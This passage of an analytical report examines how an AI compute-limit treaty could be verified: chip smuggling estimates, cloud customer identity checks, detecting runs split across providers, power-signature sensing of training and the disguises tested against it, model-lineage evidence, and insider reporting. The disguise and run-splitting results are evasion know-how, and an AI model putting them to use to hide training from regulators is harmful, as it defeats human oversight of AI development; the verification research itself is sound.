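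The missing chips are unlikely to all be in one place. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggling alone could account for most of the missing million, and much of that trade is in small lots. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The million-chip limit can't rule out a cluster that small, but it would be about large enough for a run just over the threshold of the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues.

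The limit also doesn't cover chips whose owner is known. A company with a million declared chips could use some of them for an undeclared run, or rent them to a customer who uses them for one.

When Epoch AI counts who owns chips, it credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than the tenant. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, although it owned very little of that hardware. Google DeepMind was using about 1.6 million, less than a third of what its parent company owned. The 90% interval for that estimate is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips. The estimates for the five leading developers add up to about 6.1 million, or 30% of the world total. Most of the world's AI chips therefore had other users, and a list of owners would not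 show who they were.

The owner's name can also mislead. Epoch assigns ownership without strict legal criteria, and some of the chips it credits to a technology company belong partly to outside investors through a company set up for that purpose. An invoice for a lawful data centre may therefore name a firm with no staff and no history, and investigators who treat every such firm as suspicious will waste a lot of time.

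### Checking who the customer is

Banks have to verify who their customers are before opening an account, a practice called "know your customer". Under the same practice, a cloud company would establish a customer's legal identity, and the owners of any corporate customer, before renting out large numbers of chips. Cloud companies already collect billing names, payment cards, internet addresses and login times. These records help link accounts to each other, but they do not prove identity, because a customer can enter any name that matches a working means of payment.

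An executive order of January 2021 required the US Commerce Department to write identity rules for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Three years later, the department proposed rules that would have required the companies to verify foreign customers and their owners, and to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalizing them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government cannot enforce its existing chip policies, or learn how others get around them, without a scheme of this kind.

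According to Epoch's smuggling report, current American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips located outside China, subject to restrictions on the end use and a check against sanctions lists. The check stops a sanctioned company that applies under its own name, but it misses a newly registered subsidiary that isn't on any list. The European AI Act doesn't fill this gap because it places its duties on whoever provides the model. Only two of the eight treaty proposals would require providers of computing power to check their customers.

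An identity check on a company depends on good information about its beneficial owner, the individual who ultimately owns or controls it, possibly through other companies. Britain has kept a public register of beneficial owners since 2016. In the European Union, the Court of Justice ended general public access to ownership registers in 2022, although authorities can still consult them. A 2021 US law created a federal register, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. An American shell company that rents chips today may therefore have no entry in the federal register.

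Registers also rely on information supplied by the companies themselves, so a false declaration can stand for years if nobody checks it. They usually apply a threshold, often 25% of the shares, so a company with five equal shareholders may have no beneficial owner by shareholding. Even an accurate register of shareholders would miss a state that directs a private firm without owning any of it.

An investigator can check whether a company is a shell without knowing who owns it. A genuine buyer of 5,000 chips needs a data hall with several megawatts of power and people to run it. If the company has neither, it is probably buying for someone else. US prosecutors made this argument in a recent smuggling case. Epoch reports that all known diversion cases have involved middlemen.

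### What anti-money-laundering practice offers

Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to check customers' identities, monitor their transactions and report suspicious ones to a government office, which can combine reports from many banks. Criminals split large payments into small ones to stay below a reporting threshold, which is known as structuring. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, point out that a developer could split a training run for the same reason.

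A broader version of the idea would combine company registers, customs declarations, building permits, leases, grid connections and job advertisements in one database. Each record might look ordinary by itself, but comparing them could reveal that a company that imported servers in one country shares a director with one that leased a hall in another. Much of this information is public, so researchers could begin without a treaty. Bank records are not public, so two of the eight proposals include financial intelligence.

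Detection rates for other financial offenses give reason for modest expectations. To guess what share of chip diversion is ever detected, Epoch drew on rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and settled on a median of 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%. Tax evasion and corporate fraud are loose analogies, and a government investigating one particular building has a much easier task than one searching an entire economy. Epoch also points out that catching a repeat offender tends to expose earlier transactions, which helps assign blame afterwards but is less useful for stopping a run that will finish in three months.

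Banking also differs in practice, because banks need licences, have staff for this work and face heavy penalties if they neglect it. Landlords with a single data hall and distributors that sell servers mostly have no comparable duty to ask what customers want the space or servers for. Extending such duties to the largest cloud companies would be fairly simple, but covering every firm that could supply 260 chips would take much more work.

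### Which government can demand the records

A government can use records only if it can obtain them, which often depends on the nationality of the company that holds them. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it, so identifying the operator in this sense reveals little about the user or controller.

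American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects, which accounted for 5% of the investment, though this is probably an underestimate because information from China is scarce. International law allows a state to claim authority over its own companies abroad, and both the United States and China have laws that require their companies to hand over data stored in other countries. If an American cloud company runs a suspicious data hall in a third country, the US government could demand the customer's name from the company's headquarters.

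Richardson and colleagues combined this with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies also operate 48% of the rest, the United States could claim authority over 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or about 76%, of the total. They call this a rough estimate, and it uses investment as a proxy for computing power. It also measures legal claims, not results. The host country may have a competing claim, and the company might be unable to obey one government without breaking the other's law.

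Richardson and colleagues found no operator for 53% of the projects in the dataset, which made up 36% of the investment, or about $130 billion out of $360 billion. Some of these projects were still in planning and may not have chosen an operator. The team used public sources and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, so the figure reflects what outsiders could learn about announced projects two years ago. A government with access to permits and contracts would do better, but unannounced projects would probably be harder to trace.

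### A run divided among cloud companies

A user who rents from several companies, at once or one after another, may stay below the reporting threshold at each. Seferis and Fist argue that cloud companies could probably detect this using information they mostly already have. Each company would record how many machines a customer reserved and for how long, how fast the machines exchanged data with each other, how much data went in and out of the data centre, and how much energy the job used. It would not need to read the customer's code or training data.

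The companies would use these measurements to pick out jobs that might be training, which requires telling different kinds of computing apart. They would screen for jobs well below the legal threshold, to catch the pieces of a run that had been split up. If the law applied at 10²⁶ FLOP, for instance, screening could begin at 10²⁴. For each customer, a program would then add up the jobs that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time while exchanging large amounts of data. It would flag the customer for inspection if the total passed the legal threshold, or if the combined speed was high enough to finish a frontier model within three or four years.

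Somebody has to see all of a customer's jobs to add them up across companies, so the companies would share the size of each large job and the customer's identity, either with each other or with a central regulator. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing names with codes to protect privacy. The companies would have to use the same code for the same customer, or the program would count it as more than one.

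The scheme's weakest point is that it can detect a run divided among several accounts only after somebody has established that the accounts belong together. The program takes one customer's identity as its input and gathers that customer's jobs, so if a user has rented through three shell companies, it will examine three customers and may find nothing wrong with any of them. Seferis and Fist assume that identity checks solve this problem. They write that cloud companies already have to carry out these checks, but the stalled American proposal puts that in doubt.

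A regulator could instead look first for jobs that exchange data, regardless of the names on the accounts. Seferis and Fist note that parts of a run working in parallel would send each other large amounts of data at regular intervals, and that an ordinary training job has little reason to communicate with the outside world. But 1,000 flagged jobs would mean nearly 500,000 pairs to compare, and the companies would have to share detailed traffic records as well as totals.

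Several other assumptions support the claim that detection is feasible. One is that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. That is plausible for the largest runs, but dozens of companies could host a run that uses a few hundred chips, and a developer that owns its chips has no cloud company to report it. Seferis and Fist also assume that developers are in a hurry. They would count it as a success if evasion took three years or more, because other developers would have advanced by then. If a treaty stopped other developers from advancing, a model that took three years could still be the most capable in the world.

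Nobody has tested the method on real frontier workloads. Seferis and Fist reason through the possible cases and find that it would fail if the parts of a run could train almost independently, exchanging very little data. They considered this unproven at large scale because published experiments had used models of at most a billion parameters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, has since cited a model of 72 billion parameters trained in this way. That is still well short of the frontier, but it makes it less safe to assume that frontier models can't be trained this way.

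### Many small sites and one operator

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied developers who use their own hardware. His simulation suggests that a run spread over many small sites, each too small to require registration, could exceed some of the thresholds in existing laws and proposals. The simulation extrapolates from experiments much smaller than the runs it describes, and he acknowledges substantial uncertainty at the largest scales.

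He doubts that monitoring internet traffic would help much, and recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and protection for whistleblowers instead. Chip tracking particularly suits the problem because a scattered run is less efficient, so it needs more chips and is harder to assemble from untracked stock. A chip register could also include location checks, in which a chip answers a coded message from a computer at a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away. If many chips stopped answering at once, that would also be a warning.

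Rahman would also make the rule for which sites have to register count the chips' memory as well as their speed. Memory limits how large a model a site can hold, and a rule based on speed alone misses some sites with plenty of memory. The change would add more sites to the register with a name attached.

Rahman points out that a regulator that found one of these sites might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, a room with fewer than 16 H100s may well be lawful, and there is a violation only if that room and others are working on the same model. A government therefore has to show that scattered sites have a common operator before it can show a violation, whereas with a single large data centre it can establish the violation first and look for the operator afterwards.

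Evidence for a common operator varies greatly in strength. If one distributor supplies a tenth of all small sites in a country, any site it supplies will share that distributor with about a tenth of the others by chance. A shared landlord or a similar delivery date is equally weak evidence. Unrelated companies are much less likely to pay for their servers from the same bank account, or to give the same engineer the keys to eight of their server rooms. Forensic accountants and whistleblowers can reveal these links, but chip registers mostly cannot. Even a shared bank account may lead only to a leasing company with many honest customers, so investigators would still have to find out who was paying that company.

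## Measuring the computers at work and examining the finished model

Sales records and cloud accounts can show who has enough chips for a large training run, but neither they nor monthly electricity bills show whether those chips are training anything. The second-to-second pattern of a data hall's power use is quite different when its chips are training a model than when they are serving one to customers, and several research groups have tried to detect training from that difference.

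### Why training has a rhythm

In a large run, each chip works through its own batch of examples and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then exchange and combine their results, and none of them can begin the next step until the exchange ends. They draw much more power while calculating than while communicating. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) points out that because the chips wait for each other, their power swings add up instead of averaging out. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) estimate in *EasyRider* that a job on 50,000 GPUs, the type of AI chip Nvidia makes, might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating.

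Serving a model to users produces no such regular pattern in power use. Requests arrive at irregular times, and the serving software adds and removes them at every step, so the power fluctuates over a broad range of frequencies. Separate groups of chips also fluctuate independently. The total swing in power from 10,000 chips is 10,000 times that of one chip if they fluctuate together, but only about 100 times (the square root of 10,000) if they fluctuate independently. Training therefore stands out more clearly as a cluster grows.

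The beat is often about once a second, but the length of a cycle depends on the model, the batch size, the network and the hardware. The power trace that Jensen and colleagues used to test their equipment has its largest dips about 22 seconds apart. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, cite studies in which the calculating phase takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle.

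### Three places to put a sensor

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the readings Nvidia's chips already report about their power, temperature, memory and data traffic. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre.

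| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the sensor | Power cables of one chip | Inside the chip | Power supply of the facility |
| Readings per second | 10 million | 1 | 2 or more |
| What the monitor must trust | Its own probe | The chip's reports about itself | Its own meter |
| Data | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised five-second recordings | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | Simulated power traces |
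| Main result | 97% accuracy | 98.2% accuracy | At least 96% of undisguised runs found within five minutes |
| Hardest disguises | 48–88% found, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 43–87% found | At least 87% found over a day |

These percentages measure different things. Accuracy combines missed training with false alarms, and it depends on the mix of examples. In Gargiulo and Kulp's ordinary recordings, a program that always answered "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the windows that contained no training. If it judged a chip every 30 seconds, it would raise 88 false alarms per chip per day, so a monitor would have to combine many readings before acting. Kimpson and colleagues instead fixed the false-alarm rate first, at 1% for the five-minute result and 0.1% for the one-day result.

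A single chip has no other chips to wait for, so Gargiulo and Kulp relied mainly on a different sign of training. At the end of each training step, the chip updates the model's parameters, which it doesn't do when serving a model. Memory speed limits the update, so the current briefly dips and fluctuates differently. The detector worked on models that were new to it, and it was still 95% accurate when the researchers used only one in every 256 readings. However, they recorded only one H200, and a training run large enough to matter for a treaty would use hundreds or thousands of chips.

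They also tested four ways of disguising training as serving, each with a detector trained on examples of the other three. The detectors caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time but had trouble with the fourth. The extra rule, which searches for the dip directly, fixed most of this problem. They set the rule to cause no false alarms on their existing recordings, but it added some on recordings they had held back. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% in the four models for which they report this figure.

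In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then retrained their detector. On average, it recognised 95.2% of workloads with disguises it had not seen before. The range of 43% to 87% comes from a harder test, in which the disguise's designer could inspect an earlier version of the detector. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised runs spread over several GPUs, which resemble a large run more closely, though these servers had at most eight GPUs.

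All of this depends on genuine readings. An operator who controls the machine can report false values or replay old ones, and improving the detector will not solve this. Rahman and Tajdari say that chips would need tamper-resistant readings, signed transmission and protected monitoring software. A cloud company can check a tenant more easily, because the tenant controls its own programs but not the machine they run on. Rahman and Tajdari's method therefore gives cloud companies a way to recognise training on their own chips, which Seferis and Fist's scheme for detecting divided runs assumes they can do.

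### The facility meter

The meter simulated by Kimpson and colleagues would need no access to individual chips. Their program cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then searches for a beat that persists from frame to frame and changes frequency only slowly. Each possible path through the frames gets a score:

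V = (total strength of the beat − total change in frequency) ÷ number of frames.

Strength is measured on a logarithmic scale relative to the typical strength in the same frame, and change is the number of frequency steps between frames. The program reports training if the best path scores above a threshold that only 1% of simulated traces without a large training run exceed. It allows some drift because an overheated chip or a congested network can slow a real run. In the simulation, a simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 59% of runs whose frequency drifted slightly.

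An ordinary billing meter is far too slow for this. Detection requires at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the detection rate fell to 32%.

Of the eight disguises the team simulated, only one hid a large share of runs, and only in extreme forms. The strongest form escaped detection in 73% of five-minute windows. But as evidence accumulated, the program caught 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have escaped however long the meter ran. In a small training experiment, the same disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result. If that held for large models, which nobody has shown, a 90-day run would take about 174 days on the same chips, which would give the monitor more time.

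The results depend on how realistic the simulation is. Ko and Zhu based their model of training on published measurements, but could not test it quantitatively because companies keep facility-scale data private. Kimpson and colleagues built the model of serving themselves and have not checked it against real traces. They also searched only for beats within their chosen range, and the 22-second dips in Jensen and colleagues' trace, at about 0.05 cycles per second, are far below that range. A monitor could search for slower beats by using longer frames, but would have to test the method again.

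Data-centre engineers are also working to remove the signal, for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) quotes the head of a power-equipment company as saying that a one-gigawatt facility may draw 1.5 gigawatts for a split second. Google Cloud reports that a change to its software cut power fluctuations by nearly 50% in a test. NVIDIA sells power supplies with built-in energy storage, which it says reduce peak demand on the grid by up to 30%. The batteries in Jensen and colleagues' prototype spread a sudden drop in power draw over tens of seconds.

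Partial smoothing may not matter much. When Kimpson and colleagues removed half of the signal around the beat's frequency, detection hardly changed. Removing 90% or more cut the detection rate to between 45% and 63% at the worst frequencies, and a large enough battery could erase the beat. The monitor would then have to put its meter between the battery and the chips. If the batteries are in the racks, as in the prototype, the meter has to go there too, and the monitor loses the advantage of measuring from the edge of the site.

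The method can also mistake other work for training. The team simulated five loads that trained no model but repeated on a similar cycle, including a service that received requests at regular intervals and an oscillating power controller. Its detectors flagged all five in at least 97% of traces. The researchers also measured an Nvidia A100 and found that real controllers do oscillate like this. A lawful customer who runs a model over millions of documents in large batches might also produce a regular cycle.

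### The size of a run and the operator's declaration

Even a correct detection doesn't show that a run is above a compute threshold. Total energy use doesn't settle this either, because the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the clock speed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule per operation on A100s using one common format. An operator could do its declared work with little energy, claim that the work needed more, and use the difference for other work.

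They express the resulting uncertainty as

β = largest hidden computation that fits the power readings ÷ maximum computation the machine could do in its declared format.

Their worst-case estimate is 1.16, so energy measurements alone cannot rule out a hidden job as large as the machine's entire rated capacity. This is a cautious upper limit, but they also demonstrated hidden work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity without raising total energy use. The limit falls to 0.059 if the monitor can repeat the declared work, observe the chips' operating conditions and make many assumptions about the hidden work. Nobody yet has a deployable way to observe those conditions. An inspector who knows how many chips were running and for how long can use the hardware formula to calculate an upper limit on the total computation. The power meter helps mainly by showing how long the training rhythm lasted.

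*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that records a chip's supply current while the chip does its declared work, then flags any later current that looks different. The monitor therefore does not need to recognise training. In a test on a single H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared serving, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for most of that time and served a model for only about half an hour, so the data are compatible with up to six false alarms per hour of serving.

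An alarm from this method means only that the chip did undeclared work, which might be an unlisted physics calculation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions but does not establish a violation. The method also depends on an honest initial recording. If the operator trains a model during that recording, the detector can learn to treat training as declared work, with no sign that it has failed. The monitor has no recording to compare with if the operator has declared nothing, so the method suits known data centres whose owners have agreed to inspection.

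### What false alarms add up to

Suppose a regulator meters 500 clusters, tests each of them once a day, and accepts a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per test. If nobody is breaking the rules, the expected number of alarms is

500 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 183 a year,

or one every two days. How much a single alarm means then depends on how common unregistered runs are. Suppose one of the 500 clusters carries out a 90-day unregistered run each year, and the daily test detects it 87% of the time. On a randomly chosen day, a given cluster has about a 0.05% chance of being in the middle of that run. An alarm raises this to about 30%. If there were only one such run every ten years, the same alarm would raise it to about 4%. Either figure could justify a telephone call to the facility, but neither would justify naming the operator as an offender.

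Alarms on successive days seem to be much stronger evidence than a single alarm. If false alarms are independent, an innocent cluster has a one-in-a-million chance (0.001 × 0.001) of raising them on two given consecutive days. Across 500 clusters, the regulator would expect about 0.18 such pairs a year, or one every five or six years. False alarms on three consecutive days would almost never happen.

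Errors on consecutive days may well not be independent, though. If a faulty power controller or a customer's nightly batch job sets off the alarm on Monday, it will probably still be there on Tuesday. Suppose an innocent cluster that raises an alarm has a 50% chance of raising another the next day. The regulator should then expect about 91 pairs of false alarms a year, 500 times as many as if the alarms were independent. Missed runs can persist too. The simulated runs that went undetected for a whole day had beats at particular frequencies, so the same meter would probably have missed them the next day as well. A different kind of sensor, or an explanation from the facility that inspectors can check, would add more information than another day of identical readings.

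The 0.1% false-alarm rate is uncertain. Kimpson and colleagues designed their one-day test to have that rate and saw three false alarms in 2,000 simulated runs. This result is consistent with a true rate between 0.05% and 0.44%, or about 90 to 800 false alarms a year for the 500 clusters. They warn that a real facility could behave differently from the simulated one, and that a regulator would need to calibrate the test on each facility's own readings.

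The total of 183 also assumes that the regulator restarts the test each day. If Kimpson and colleagues' test instead runs without restarting, an innocent cluster has at most a 0.1% chance of ever raising an alarm, provided the readings behave as the simulation assumes. The expected number of false alarms across the 500 clusters is then at most 500 × 0.001, or 0.5, however long the monitoring lasts. But innocent readings tend to lower the running score, so after months of ordinary serving, a new training run would take a long time to raise the score to the alarm level. Frequent restarts are probably worth the extra false alarms when the aim is to catch a run that could begin on any day.

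### From an activity to an operator

All these measurements require someone to have already found the site and to have access to it or its data. They identify an activity, but even a perfect detector would not by itself reveal the user, let alone the controller, because the current in a cable is the same whoever the customer is.

Timing can still help. If the rhythm starts at 14:10 on a Tuesday and stops for 20 minutes on Thursday, the cloud company can search its records for a job that started and paused at those times. At a site with hundreds of tenants, that could quickly narrow the search to one account. Sensors on individual chips would do this better than a facility meter, because the company knows which account has reserved which chips. The account might still belong to a shell company, and if the user is an employee working without permission, investigators would also need login records.

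The timing of power dips might also show that scattered sites belong to the same training run. If several server rooms train one model in close synchrony, a delay in one should make the others wait, so their power draw would dip at the same moments. This follows from how synchronous training works, but none of the three studies tested it. The method would fail for runs whose sites rarely exchange data, which are also the easiest to scatter.

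### Evidence in the finished model

A trained model can provide evidence about who made it. Investigators are much better off if they have the parameters, from a seized server or a public release, than if they can only send the model questions and read its answers.

Developers usually start a new model by setting its parameters to random numbers. Two models that start from different random numbers normally end up with unrelated values for corresponding parameters, even if their designs are identical. Training an existing model a little further, however, changes most values only slightly. Comparing two models' parameters can therefore show that one descends from the other, which is also the question when one company accuses another of copying its model.

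A model's descent also affects whether there was a violation. A suspicious model may turn out to be a lightly modified copy of one that another developer published. Most of the computation then took place elsewhere, perhaps lawfully, and the modification itself normally stays below the Commission's one-third limit.

For a model without a known ancestor, investigators can count the parameters, P, in the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, but they cannot read the amount of training data, D, from the file. A model with 70 billion parameters, all active for every token, would have needed about 24 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 2.4 trillion to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP of the ban that Scher and colleagues propose. Investigators would need other evidence to determine whether the developer had that much data or used the same data several times.

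The tokeniser, which splits text into word fragments from a fixed list, is another clue. Developers usually compile the list by counting which fragments occur most often in a sample of text, so it can reflect the languages and kinds of documents in that sample. But developers often reuse public tokenisers, so two models may share one only because both developers downloaded the same file. A list that only one company has used would be much better evidence.

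If investigators have only the model's answers, they can put the same questions to known models and compare. Similar answers are weaker evidence than similar parameters, because models learn from much of the same internet text and a developer can train a new model on an older model's answers without access to its parameters. Some developers plant a fingerprint by training a model to give a peculiar reply to a secret phrase. If a suspect model gives the same reply, it probably descends from theirs. The match identifies the developer of the original model, who may be the victim of a theft.

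False alarms are a problem here too. Suppose a similarity test wrongly matches unrelated models 1% of the time. An investigator who compares a suspect model with 600 known ones should expect six false matches. One of the known models will always be the closest match, even if the suspect model is unrelated to all of them. The investigator therefore has to know how similar unrelated models usually are before treating the closest match as evidence.

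Even a correct match identifies only the model's ancestor, not the operator who trained it. If the ancestor's parameters are public, anyone could have downloaded them, so the match rules out almost nobody. A large unregistered run that started from random numbers may have no ancestor to find. A match with a private model that only one company possessed would be the most useful, but investigators would still have to consider whether somebody had stolen the model or taken it to a new job.

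The finished model also comes too late to stop the run, and others may already have copied it by then. But developers save intermediate copies during training in case the hardware fails, and investigators could make the same comparisons with one of those while the run continues. To get one, they would need access to the storage or help from someone inside the project, who could probably also tell them who is running it.

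## Insiders, intelligence services and estimates of how long secrecy lasts

The engineers on a training run know whose model they are training, and whoever approves the budget usually knows who ordered it. One of these people could name the user, and perhaps the controller, in a single conversation, whereas satellite images and power readings can at best show which building is involved and what is happening there.

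How much an insider can reveal depends on their job. An electrician in a rented hall may know only who the landlord is, while a cloud company's account manager knows the name on the account. If a ministry is behind the run, perhaps only a director and a finance officer know it. Leaders who fear leaks tell each group only what it needs to know, so fewer people can usually identify the run's controller than its landlord or account holder.

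Insiders can also be mistaken, hold a grudge or want a reward. But they give investigators something specific, such as a job's start time, to check against power readings and the cloud company's records.

### Reaching the people who know

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to obtain such information: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. Their whistleblower programme would let employees confidentially read some of what their employer had told inspectors, so that they could spot false statements. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, making it harder for the employer to silence them or tell who had talked. The programme could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards.

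Interviews are meant to catch people who don't intend to reveal anything. Colleagues who have agreed on a false story may contradict each other when inspectors question them separately. The inspectors would keep to a narrow list of agreed questions to protect trade secrets.

Both methods work best when the inspected state cooperates, but intelligence agencies can recruit sources and intercept messages without that cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

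In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart call whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective" because they have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. Baker and colleagues, however, think each of the three methods could in principle verify compliance by itself but rate their effectiveness as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

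Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective way to find covert projects. He proposes rewards modelled on the American securities whistleblower programme, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state project may never pay a fine, so a government would probably have to fund the reward itself. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which could matter more than money to someone in an authoritarian country.

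He also suggests sting operations, in which officers pose as recruiters for a covert project or as chip buyers. He would fund research into lie detection, although he acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

Agencies can also watch the experts themselves. Scher's overall estimate is that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI development. If several of them stop publishing and move to the same town, an agency has a lead before anyone has seen the building where they work. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. Such silence points to a country and a field, but an agency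 would still need a source to learn which organisation was responsible.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will fill the information environment with noise and disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where an officer will meet a source.

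### Why small projects leak less

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers listed for three well-known models. OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4, including 85 core contributors. Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. The companies define a contributor differently, and the lists probably omit builders, maintenance staff and suppliers, who could also report something.

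A simple formula shows how much the number matters. If each of N people has the same chance p of making a usable report in a year, and they decide independently, then the chance of at least one report within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × t).

The table assumes that p is 1%. Nobody has measured this figure, so the results are only an illustration.

| People who know | Chance of a report within 90 days | Chance within a year |
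|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 18% |
| 85 | 19% | 57% |
| 287 | 51% | 94% |
| 1,254 | 96% | Nearly 100% |

Someone would probably report a project the size of GPT-4's within a year, but the odds are about even that a 90-day run would end first. Preparation improves the chance of a report in time, because people have to buy chips, lease or build a hall and hire staff before a run begins. An insider may therefore report the project months before there is any training for a sensor to detect.

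The assumption that people decide independently is doubtful, because a state can vet and watch its staff, which makes all of them less likely to report. Scher guesses that a legal ban with criminal penalties would cut frontier AI research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Such a ban would make a covert project harder to staff, but the people who still joined would probably be more committed and less likely to talk.

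Many people on a contributor list did research that a secret project could skip. Repeating a published method on 260 chips, enough to exceed the limit in the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, might take only a few engineers. An employee who misuses an employer's chips may act alone.

Automation further reduces the number of insiders. Baker and colleagues expect that some leaders and data-centre staff would remain even if AI could do all the engineering. They suggest that developers could be required to train the AI systems doing this engineering to refuse forbidden work and report it, though the people in charge might remove that behaviour.

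Splitting a run over many sites makes each site harder to see, but it may involve more landlords, technicians and suppliers. An unusual hiding place also requires specialist contractors. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have experience building data centres under water, so an agency with a source in one of them might hear of such a project early.

### How large a hidden project could be

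The most detailed public attempt to model a covert project is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, the United States and China agree to keep their AI chips in data centres that both can audit. The plan assumes that neither country trusts the other and so has to allow for cheating, which is why the group estimated how much China could hide.

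They assume that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the United States carries out its side competently. Their 80% interval for what China could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. Their median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for later detection. In the branch of the scenario where China runs a covert project, they assume about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is somewhat less than Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, so the amount is plausible, although those chips went to many buyers.

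The scenario's main argument is that a hidden project would be too slow. It estimates that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, with roughly half used for AI research and development. The open projects would then have about 200 times as much computing power as the hidden one. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says that investigators would trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly through customer records and the size of the data centres. A project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach the point where AI rapidly improves itself.

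To win, a covert project has to stay hidden and also progress fast enough. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10% in this scenario. In symbols,

P(success) = P(undetected) × P(fast enough, if undetected) < 0.10.

This limit combines the chance of staying hidden with the chance of being fast enough, so it does not mean that detection is 90% likely. A project with an 80% chance of staying hidden and a 10% chance of being fast enough would have an 8% chance of success, and so would one with the two figures reversed. The authors think it very likely that someone would find a project of this size. They are more confident about 2040, partly because they expect lie detectors and monitoring technology to exist by then. They also say that their team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

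A more immediate difficulty is that their test of success is far more demanding than exceeding a compute threshold. At 50% utilisation, 500,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days and 10²⁷ in 47 days. A project the authors consider too small to win a decade-long race could therefore exceed every threshold in the treaty proposals within seven weeks. A government that wants to stop a particular run has to find the project in that time, however poor its long-term prospects.

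The less-than-10% figure is also weak evidence about whether anyone would try a covert project. A reader of the group's blog objected that China might gain from the agreement simply because it slowed the United States, and might run a covert project as well, even if that project was unlikely to win.

### Would a rival's project be visible?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published a reply to the objection that states would sign its proposed treaty and then cheat. Its author concedes that some chips would escape monitoring and guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but says that nobody knows. The number should fall over time as chips wear out and searches continue. But even 10,000 H100s could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days, so the reply's optimism applies to large projects that last for years.

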